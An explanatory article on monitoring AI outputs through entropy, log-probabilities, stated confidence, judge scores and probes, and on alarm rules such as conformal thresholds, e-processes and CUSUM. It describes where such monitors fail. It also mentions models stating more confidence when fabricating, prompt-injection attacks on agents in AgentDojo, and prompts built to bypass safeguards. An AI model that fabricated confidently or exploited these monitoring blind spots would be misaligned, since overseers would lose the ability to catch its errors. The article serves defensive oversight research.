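# Monitoring AI outputs by scalar statistics alone: entropy, perplexity, confidence and judge scores

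## What does it mean to monitor an AI system without reading its output?

A scalar monitor is a rule for deciding what to do with an AI system's output based on one or a few numbers about it, without access to the text. Some of these numbers come from the system itself, such as the probability that a language model gave to each word it wrote. Others are scores from a second model that has read the answer. Depending on these numbers, the rule may release the answer, withhold it, pass the question to a stronger model or call in a human reviewer. A content-reading monitor is a person or a model that examines the text or the actions before deciding.

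The usual reason for working from numbers is cost. Suppose a service answers a million questions a day and can pay for careful readings of 20,000 answers, or 2 percent. If one answer in twenty is wrong, a random sample of that size will catch about 1,000 of the day's 50,000 errors. A number that tends to be higher for wrong answers would let the service focus its readings where errors are more common. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) write that using a model as a judge has become the standard way to monitor a deployed system, but its cost grows with traffic, so operators judge a small portion of outputs and leave the rest unmonitored. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) treat the problem as a budgeting question and compare ways of allocating expensive checks to 10, 20 or 30 percent of queries.

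### The numbers a language model produces

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the model processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, then computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which can have 100,000 or more entries. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. This gives positive numbers that sum to one, which form a probability distribution over the next token. A sampling rule picks a token from this distribution, the model adds it to the text, and the process repeats. An answer of 200 tokens therefore produces 200 distributions. The model has to compute these distributions anyway to write the answer, so monitors that use them need little extra computation.

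The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. It is 0 for a token the model is certain of and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for developers who use Google's models, Dong (2025) gives the example of a model labeling a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The label "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.02, "Positive" −4.82 and "Negative" −5.63, or probabilities of about 98, 0.8 and 0.4 percent. The margin is the gap between the two most likely tokens, here 4.80 on the logarithmic scale. Dong suggests sending a case to a human when the margin is small. Other authors calculate the margin from the probabilities themselves, so a threshold from one paper may be meaningless in another.

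Perplexity condenses the log-probabilities of a whole text into one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ the probability of the i-th. Take an answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95. Their log-probabilities are −0.105, −0.223, −0.693 and −0.051, the average is −0.268, and exp(0.268) is about 1.31. Loosely, the model was as unsure at each step as if it had been choosing among 1.31 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean certainty throughout. For real answers the values are often just as close to 1: in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe for developers, a small model's one-sentence answer about AI's growth over the last decade has a perplexity of 1.16, and its answer about AI's future 1.23.

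Without averaging, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the four token probabilities, 0.34. That product shrinks with every further token, so long answers look improbable merely because they are long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that dividing by length has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a single uncertain token. The third token in the example, with a probability of 0.5, contributes 0.69 of the total of 1.07. In an answer of a hundred tokens, with the other ninety-nine at 0.99, the same token would leave the perplexity at only 1.02, even if it decided the one digit that mattered.

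Token entropy looks at the whole distribution at a step instead of at the token that came out of it:

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary. A distribution of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of about 0.39 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One of 0.99 and 0.01 has about 0.06. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, give the range: from 0, when one token has all the probability, to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. For 100,000 tokens that ceiling is about 11.5 nats.

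*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) states that when a model samples from its own distribution, the expected log-probability of the next token equals minus the entropy. For example, with next-token probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the model picks the leading token nine times in ten, for a negative log-probability of 0.105, and one of the others one time in ten, for 3.0. The average is 0.39, which is the entropy. The difference between the negative log-probability and the entropy therefore averages zero at every step, however good or bad the reasoning has been so far, so the paper's monitor uses the log-probability of the chosen token as only one of several components. The rule fails when the system always takes the most likely token. In the example, the negative log-probability is then always 0.105 while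 the entropy stays at 0.39, so perplexity understates the uncertainty in the model's distributions.

A monitor still has to reduce a long series of such values to something it can act on. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compute six summaries of one answer: the highest entropy at any step, the mean entropy, the mean entropy over the first 20 tokens, the lowest probability of the top-ranked token at any step, the mean margin between the top two tokens, and the mean negative log-probability. These reflect different guesses about whether trouble shows up at a single step, in the opening tokens or across the whole answer. Choosing between perplexity, mean log-probability and the geometric mean of the token probabilities makes no such difference, because they are one measurement on three scales and always rank a set of answers in the same order.

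Stated confidence requires none of this machinery. The operator asks the model how sure it is, through any chat interface, and the model writes a probability or a rating. The result may be coarser than it looks. Goel and colleagues asked small open models to rate their confidence on a scale up to ten as they worked through chains of arithmetic. The ratings collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and the researchers could not distinguish the error rates at those ends.

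A judge score is a number a second model gives an output after reading it. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had GPT-5.4 Mini rate answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The score depends on the judge's instructions as much as on the answer, and their prompt was already known to favour longer answers.

The probabilities a model computes describe which token is likely to come next, not whether its answer is right. OpenAI's recipe gives the example of a question-answering system that must first decide whether an article contains enough information to answer. Although the article only partly covered two of the questions, the model replied "False" to one with 99.1 percent probability and "True" to the other with 99.6 percent.

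### What an interface leaves out

Calculating entropy requires the full probability distribution, which customers who use a model over the internet seldom get. Some providers return no probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists a limit of 20 token probabilities per position, and Dong gives the same maximum for Gemini.

Those 20 tokens usually hold nearly all of the probability. *HALT* (2026) found that they covered between 95 and 99.7 percent of it across 12 language models. Papers differ in how they handle the remainder. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro leave the missing tokens out of the sum. *HALT* rescales the visible 20 so that their probabilities add up to one. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which uses entropy to locate errors in machine-read documents, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) both assign the leftover probability to a single imaginary token.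 All three methods understate the true entropy because they ignore how the model spread its probability among the hidden tokens.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) derives an upper bound on the gap by assuming the worst case, in which the leftover probability is spread evenly. If a share Q remains and n tokens divide it equally, the missing terms add up to Q · log(n/Q). Many systems sample only from the 50 most likely tokens, which leaves 30 unseen. If those 30 share 5 percent of the probability, the missing entropy is at most 0.32 nats. If the system can sample from its whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound rises to 0.73 nats, nearly twice the entropy of the three-token example above. At the favourable end of *HALT*'s range, where 0.3 percent is left over, the bound for the same vocabulary is 0.05 nats.

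Losing the tail of the distribution seems to do little harm in practice, at least for ranking answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recomputed their statistics for Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, from the full vocabulary on three sets of mathematics and physics problems. Scores for how well the mean, the maximum and similar summaries separated right from wrong answers changed by less than 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores for measures of the shape of the entropy distribution changed by up to about 0.03, and for those the truncated version did better. This comparison covers only one model and one kind of task. Open-ended writing would be a harder test, because many continuations are reasonable and the tail may be fatter.

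### Two kinds of blindness

Entropy and judge scores both reach the deciding rule as bare numbers, but the numbers have very different histories.

Monitoring entropy doesn't require anyone to read the text. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible outputs, and nothing in the formula refers to truth, harm or intent. Entropy can be high because the model is inventing a date, or because a greeting has a dozen natural openings. It can be as low for dangerous instructions as for a cake recipe. An operator can use entropy to detect harm only after establishing that the two are correlated in the case at hand. Most of the evidence for entropy concerns wrong answers to factual and mathematical questions, and it does not carry over to harmful or deceptive output without new tests.

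A judge score comes from a model that reads the text, but the rule that acts on the score uses only the number. An operator can tell the judge to look for harm, and the score will then be related to harm. However, the score reduces everything the judge found to one number, so a 4 out of 10 may stand for a rude tone, a wrong dose or a refusal to help, and the rule has to treat them alike. Judge scores also save less money than the other statistics, because someone must pay for the judge to read every answer it scores. They save money by reducing human review and by allowing automation, since a program can act on a number immediately.

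Stated confidence fits neither description well. The model that wrote the answer has it in its context when it produces the rating, so in a sense the text has been read, but not independently. The rating is also generated text, and training can change how sure a model sounds without changing how often it is right.

Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor who sees only text lacks evidence that the numbers contain. In their example, a user asks what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest reply is to give the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't, but a fluent invented summary reads the same in both cases. They prove that if checking such a reply takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor's rewards are also the same in both cases, so training on those rewards cannot teach a model to behave differently in them. The proof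 doesn't apply to a reader who can look the study up, or to mistakes that are visible in the text, such as a slip in algebra. Where it does apply, it gives a reason to monitor the model's probabilities as well as its words, since the model may arrive at an invented summary differently from a remembered one.

### Semantic entropy and probes

Two well-known methods end in a single number and yet have some access to content.

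Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide notice in *Nature*, starts from a defect of entropy over words. A model that answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" on three tries is unsure about phrasing and perfectly sure about the city. The method therefore has the model answer the same question several times, ten in their main experiments. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy comes from the groups:

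SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, or, in a simpler version that needs no log-probabilities, the share of the samples that fell into it. The authors cite a model which, asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes names the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Seven answers of one sort and three of the other would give a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats. Ten answers that all mean the same give zero, however they phrase it.

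A model reads the answers only to compare them with one another, and does not check whether any of them is true or safe. The method is meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. According to the paper, it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. It also takes considerable computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points to the several extra answers needed per question and to the number of comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of answers (ten answers make 45 pairs).

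A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing each token, and returns a score. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Building a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which generally only the developer or the user of an open model has. A probe doesn't take the text as input, but the activations encode much of the text's meaning, so the probe can respond to content in a way that entropy cannot. What it detects depends on the labels used to train it. Goel and colleagues trained probes to detect whether an earlier step in a calculation had been corrupted. The probes did this almost perfectly, but their scores were almost useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

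Operators can also combine the two methods. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier to predict, from the activations of a single answer, whether the semantic entropy of ten answers would have been high, so the operator only has to generate one. *ShED-HD* (2025) contrasts this with accuracy probes, which also use activations but predict directly whether the answer is a hallucination, meaning a fluent falsehood.

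### How to grade a monitor

Most studies report how well a score ranks outputs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output looks more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that good outputs tend to look more suspect than bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, while entropy over wordings averaged 0.69. Mason and Anand asked models from four open families how confident they were and obtained values between 0.28 and 0.36, which means the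 models tended to express more confidence when they fabricated.

A monitor that acts needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and the threshold fixes two further quantities. Power is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Here is a possible day at the service with a million questions, if it reads the 20,000 answers with the most suspect scores:

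| | Flagged and read | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 7,500 | 42,500 | 50,000 |
| Right answers | 12,500 | 937,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor flags 7,500 of the 50,000 errors, a power of 15 percent, and 12,500 of the 950,000 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 1.3 percent. The figures are invented, but they are roughly what an AUROC of 0.8 would yield if the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width. The readers find seven and a half times as many errors as they would in a random sample of the same size. They also miss 85 percent of the errors, which is not obvious from an AUROC of 0.8.

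A score that helps find common mistakes can be nearly useless for finding rare ones, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the problem is. AUROC, power and the false alarm rate don't reflect this. In the table, three flags in eight are correct. If the service were instead looking for 50 seriously harmful answers among the million, with the same power and false alarm rate, it would read about 13,000 acceptable answers to find seven or eight harmful ones.

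Calibration has two meanings in this literature. A probability score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Calibrating a threshold means choosing it on labelled data to meet a target. Goel and colleagues, for example, set one cutoff at the 99th percentile of the scores on clean examples, so that about 1 percent of similar clean cases will exceed it. A score with calibrated probabilities doesn't necessarily rank answers well. If 95 percent of the service's answers are right, a score that gives every answer a 95 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, halving every probability in a calibrated score that ranks well would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities wrong.

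## How is a series of scores turned into an alarm?

A monitor that follows an answer while the model is still writing it receives a new score at every token, reasoning step or turn of conversation. The simplest way to act on the series is to fix one threshold and raise an alarm the first time a score falls below it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, write this rule as

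alarm by step t if sₖ < λ for some k ≤ t

where sₖ is the score at step k, with higher values meaning safer, and λ is the threshold. For a score such as entropy, where high values are the suspect ones, the operator reverses the sign. Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.95, 0.90, 0.35, 0.88 and 0.92 and the threshold is 0.4. The alarm comes at the third step, and the later recovery does not cancel it. The system can then stop the answer, pass it to a stronger checker or call a person.

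Each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a single check wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable steps, and the checks are independent, then n checks wrongly flag a share 1 − 0.95ⁿ of acceptable answers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives this share as 22.6 percent for five checks, 40.1 percent for ten and 64.2 percent for twenty. Scores within one answer usually rise and fall together, which lowers these rates, but an operator who doesn't know how closely the scores are linked can only place the rate for ten checks between 5 and 50 percent. An agent may also try the same task several times. If a reviewer has to look at the task whenever any attempt triggers an alarm, the relevant false alarm rate is the rate per task.

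The remedy is to set the threshold using whole sequences. A sequence triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ. The operator can therefore collect finished sequences that people or a trusted checker have labelled acceptable, note the lowest score in each, and choose λ from those scores.

### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

An operator who wants a false alarm rate of 5 percent might choose the threshold that flags 5 percent of the labelled sequences. That is slightly too lax, because the threshold has been fitted to those very sequences. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, adds a small correction. For each candidate λ, the operator computes the empirical risk R̂(λ), which is the share of the n acceptable calibration sequences that λ would flag. The operator then takes the largest λ that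 satisfies

n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

where ε is the target. With 99 acceptable sequences, of which λ flags k, the left side comes to (k + 1)/100. For ε = 0.05, k can be at most four. The operator therefore sets λ at the fifth-lowest of the 99 recorded minimums, which leaves four below it. The term 1/(n+1) treats the next, unseen sequence as if it were certain to be a false alarm. With fewer than 19 calibration sequences that term alone exceeds 5 percent, and no useful threshold qualifies.

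The proof compares the next acceptable sequence with the 99 old ones. If all 100 come from the same source and their order carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the new sequence's minimum score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The sequence triggers an alarm only if that minimum is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5 percent. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and steps within a sequence can depend on one another in any way, because the unit is the whole sequence. The guarantee also holds for a score unrelated to errors, which would catch only about 5 percent of the bad outputs.

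The method does require the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold λ changes. False alarms meet this condition because raising λ can only add to them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss can both rise and fall as λ increases, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. By a binomial calculation for 99 sequences with continuous scores, the true false alarm rate will exceed 5 percent for about 44 percent of possible calibration sets, and will exceed 8 percent for nearly one in ten. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter procedure for operators who can't accept that risk. It computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate for each threshold and accepts only thresholds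 whose bound is below the target. The operator can then say, for example, with 95 percent confidence, that the threshold flags at most 5 percent of acceptable sequences.

That confidence requires more data and a more cautious threshold. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent acceptable sequences to set any threshold at these levels, and none of the 59 may trigger it. The minimum is 59 because a threshold that flags 5 percent of acceptable sequences has just over a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 58, and just under a 5 percent chance with 59. With 100 sequences, the operator may let one trigger the alarm, whereas the average guarantee would have allowed four.

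Either procedure can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates on sequences labelled bad, chooses the smallest threshold that misses few enough of them, and accepts the resulting false alarm rate.

### Accumulating evidence by betting

An alarm with a single threshold depends only on the worst score. Ten mediocre scores in a row may be better evidence of trouble than one low score, and sequential tests add up such evidence.

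Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain these tests as a gambling game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, at each step, against the hypothesis that all is well. The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so no strategy can then be expected to make money. A gambler who nonetheless grows rich has evidence that the hypothesis is false. Statisticians call a wealth process of this kind an e-process. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce a large fortune:

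P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

if the hypothesis is true. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent over the entire sequence, however long it runs and however often the operator looks.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents. After each action, a second model, the verifier, scores the work so far. The wealth is the likelihood ratio of the scores, which is the probability of the series if the final answer is wrong divided by its probability if the answer is right. Suppose that scores are either low or high, that they are independent, and that low scores make up 60 percent of the steps in failing runs and 20 percent in successful ones. Each low score multiplies the wealth by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each high score by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet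 is fair. Three low scores in a row bring the wealth to 27 and trigger the alarm. The series low, high, low, low, low takes the wealth through 3, 1.5, 4.5 and 13.5 before it crosses the line at 40.5. When the true probabilities are known, the expected logarithm of this likelihood ratio grows faster in failing runs than that of any other e-process.

In practice nobody knows those probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step that uses the scores so far to estimate the chance that the run will succeed. They then convert its output into a ratio with Bayes' rule. Estimation errors can make the bets unfair, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. They therefore prefer a version that sets the alarm line from the highest wealth reached in each successful calibration run, using the same kind of high-confidence calculation as for a simple threshold.

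An e-process judges a sequence as a whole, so a long good start counts heavily against a later alarm. In the example, twenty high scores would shrink the wealth to about one millionth, and it would take sixteen consecutive low scores to reach 20. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is better suited to a process that begins well and then changes. It adds up the logarithms of the same ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

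Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

where Zₜ is the log-likelihood ratio at step t. After the same twenty high scores the total stands at zero. Each low score then adds 1.10, and three of them bring it past log 20, which is about 3.0. An isolated low score soon fades, because every high one subtracts 0.69.

Because it resets, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on any endless stream, so we measure how long that takes on average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build a CUSUM from e-processes and prove that an alarm line of 1/α gives an average of at least 1/α steps before a false alarm, even if successive observations depend on one another. A line at 20 guarantees an average of only 20 steps. Guaranteeing 1,000 steps requires a line at 1,000, and the example then needs seven low scores in a row to raise an alarm instead of three.

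Several monitors apply this recursion to entropy. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it on the entropy of reasoning steps to detect when a model has gone from uncertain to confident. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) looks for a sustained rise in entropy within a user's prompt, which can indicate that someone has appended text designed to bypass the model's safeguards. The last reset before the alarm gives an estimate of where the added text begins.

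The formal guarantees may not hold after such adaptations. The monitor in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* scores windows of 64 tokens that start 32 tokens apart, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. It compares each window with reference windows from a similar position in other answers, which corrects for scores that drift as an answer gets longer. The paper acknowledges that overlapping windows are still not exchangeable, so its alarm accumulates scores like a CUSUM but lacks the formal guarantee. When the alarm fires, the system discards everything after the most recent reset, plus the 64 tokens before it, and the model continues from there. No method of accumulation helps if the underlying score doesn't respond to the failure. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that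 this is the case for a log-probability statistic when models are stuck in confident loops.

### A single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors given the same scores and calibration data. Two used a single threshold, one set by conformal risk control and one by the high-confidence procedure. The other two were e-valuators, one with the alarm line from Ville's inequality and one with the calibrated line.

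The first test used MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent of them, and Mistral-7B, a much weaker open model, solved 26 percent. The scores came from a process reward model, a verifier trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. All the monitors stayed within their false alarm targets except the e-valuator with Ville's line, which exceeded the 5 and 10 percent targets on Mistral's solutions. Its high power at strict targets came partly from these excess false alarms. The calibrated e-valuator and the high-confidence threshold had similar power, and the threshold from conformal risk control did somewhat better than the high-confidence one.

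The methods differed more in timing. Both thresholds flagged incorrect solutions after about half of the steps, and the e-valuators flagged them considerably later. However, the measure of delay covers only the incorrect solutions that a monitor catches. If two monitors catch the obvious errors equally early, the one that also catches some difficult errors near the end will look slower. The e-valuators caught more incorrect solutions, which may explain some of their apparent delay.

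Two further tests measured how well the monitors detect harm. FineHarm consists of single exchanges, and the score came from a small model already fine-tuned on this dataset to detect harm token by token. Power was close to 1, and was highest for the simple thresholds. The Anthropic Red Teaming data consist of longer conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The score came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and power stayed below 0.8 for every monitor, though it was highest for the calibrated e-valuator. The thresholds again raised alarms earlier on both datasets. The choice of verifier seems to have made more difference than the choice of alarm rule. Both harm scores came from models that read the text, so these results don't show that entropy or log-probability can detect harm.

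A fourth experiment, on Mistral's MATH solutions, replaced the process reward model's scores with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which the generating model has already computed. At a false alarm target near 0.3, power was about 0.5 with log-probabilities and above 0.9 with the process reward model. Flagging 30 percent of solutions at random would give a power of 0.3, so the log-probabilities helped, but not much. Measures that use the whole token distribution performed about as well as the lowest log-probability. The comparison covers one small model on one kind of problem, and a false alarm rate of 30 percent would be too high for most services.

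Sadhuka and colleagues had judged simple thresholds less favourably. They compared the e-valuator with several baselines on six datasets of mathematics and question answering. One baseline was a single threshold on the raw verifier score, set with high confidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the threshold had a power of 0.36 and the e-valuator had 0.78, with a false alarm target of 40 percent. On MATH, with a target of 30 percent, the e-valuator stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

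The two studies used different agents, verifiers and measures of delay, and each favours the method it proposes. Coarse scores may partly explain the disagreement. On HotpotQA, the threshold raised false alarms on only 12 percent of successful runs, although 40 percent was allowed, while the e-valuator raised them on 31 percent. For its tool-using agents, the study had a language model write down a probability after each action, and written probabilities tend to take only a few distinct values. If many runs share the same lowest score, the threshold has to include all of them or none. A likelihood ratio that combines several coarse scores takes many more values, so its false alarm rate can be set closer to the target. A process reward model produces continuous scores, which leaves less room for this advantage. The single threshold looks like the reasonable place to start for an operator with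 a continuous score that changes sharply after a bad step. It requires no extra models, and the calibration set doesn't need enough runs of every length to train a classifier for each step.

### Good ranking, poor alarms

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an operator uses only one, usually at a low false alarm rate. A monitor with a high AUROC can therefore miss many positive cases at the threshold in use. Gao measured this effect with probes and related monitors on four tasks. On two of them, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, monitors that combined a probe with text features had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds calibrated for at most 5 percent false alarms, they detected 64 and 72 percent of the positive cases.

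The third task came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. Both results are possible because the threshold depends on the few acceptable cases with the most suspicious scores. If those few score above every attack, the monitor detects no attacks, even though most attacks score above most acceptable cases. Each case was also scored by the worst of its ten attempts, which gave every acceptable case ten chances to produce such a score.

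Calibration failed on the same benchmark in a different way. For the two main monitors that used activations, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10 percent produced rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent on the test cases. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7 percent or higher would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test cases covered different user tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the thresholds. The fourth task, in which agents worked in a web browser, had only 23 acceptable calibration cases. These were too few to certify a threshold even at 10 percent, so the monitor had to abstain.

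Training directly for low false alarm rates can help. In one exploratory run on refusals, Gao changed the training objective to reward good ranking only where the false alarm rate was below 10 percent. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10 percent target rose from 78 to 81 percent, with fewer false alarms. A variant aimed at the 5 percent target lowered detection from 72 to 57 percent, so the approach isn't reliable yet.

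### Rare failures

The guarantees above limit the share of acceptable outputs that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and a monitor has a power of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It flags 90 bad outputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only 90 of 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 percent, are real. In general,

real share of alarms = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

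where π is the share of outputs that are bad. The same monitor gives very different results as π changes:

| Bad outputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

Higher power barely helps. If the monitor caught all 100 bad outputs in the example, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 2.0 percent. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.09 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about computer security, arguing that the false alarm rate limits a system that looks for rare intrusions.

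Recent benchmarks can hide a high share of false alarms because they contain so many bad cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples. They then tested their own detector, which uses tool names, argument counts and tool output lengths but not the text itself. Its AUROC was 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2 percent, only 7.6 percent of its alarms were real, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to distinguish from attacks moved the share of real alarms between 3.9 and 11.7 percent.

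Monitors that read the output can also raise mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, which has a language model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B, judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. It had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but fewer than 10 percent of its alarms would be real at a 2 percent attack rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models as checkers of citations. If 2 percent of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) reports a much better result for a model that judges agents' behaviour. The model catches 95.4 percent of bad cases and flags 5.6 percent of good ones, so 60 percent of its alarms are real if 8.1 percent of cases are bad. If one case in a thousand were bad, only 1.7 percent of its alarms would be real.

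Whether 1.8 percent is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm blocks the output, the monitor in the first example blocks 4,995 good outputs to stop 90 bad ones. If it only sends the output to a reader, the reader finds bad outputs about 18 times as often as in a random sample.

### When traffic changes

Exchangeability is hard to justify for a live service. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists several reasons: users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, the documents that a system retrieves change, tools feed results back into later steps, and developers update the model. A calibrated threshold can therefore become wrong within months, even if nobody changes the monitor.

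Recalibration can repair a threshold only if the score still separates good outputs from bad. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of agent sessions, and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. The AUROCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing, so no choice of threshold would have made the detectors useful there. One of the designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo.

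Where the score does still work, researchers have used betting to check whether a system is keeping to its error target. The monitor of Timans and colleagues makes a decision, learns afterwards whether it was an error, and updates a wealth process:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + b(zₜ − ε))

where zₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε is the tolerated error rate, and b is the size of the bet, fixed before the outcome is known. With ε = 0.05 and b = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.9. If errors occur 5 percent of the time, these balance out exactly. If errors become more frequent, the wealth tends to grow, and an alarm at 20 again has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. The method makes no assumption about how the traffic changes, because it tests the error rate directly.

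Many changes are harmless, and operators would soon ignore a monitor that raised an alarm at every one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. An influx of young adults changes the inputs but causes no trouble, because the training data include many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. A much older population, or a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children, would make the predictions unreliable. The method runs two betting tests, one that uses only the inputs and one that also uses outcomes. Once the first test detects a change, the second gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. If this reweighting is enough to account for the change, there is no alarm. If the second test raises an alarm while the first detects nothing unusual, the relation between inputs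 and outcomes has probably changed, as it would with the new microbe.

A model that learns while in use is harder to monitor, because each update can change both the answers and the meaning of the score. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that updates its own question-answering model every week and has promised that no more than 5 percent of released answers will fail a rule-based check. Their system first treats every threshold as unsafe. It keeps a separate bet that each of 15 candidate thresholds is safe, and releases answers only under a threshold whose bet has won enough to rule out that it is unsafe. Of the ten methods they compared, only theirs kept its guarantee on every test and still released answers. The guarantee has a margin that shrinks as released answers accumulate, so it is loosest at the start. It also assumes that lower confidence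 means a higher error rate and that performance drifts only slowly between recalibrations.

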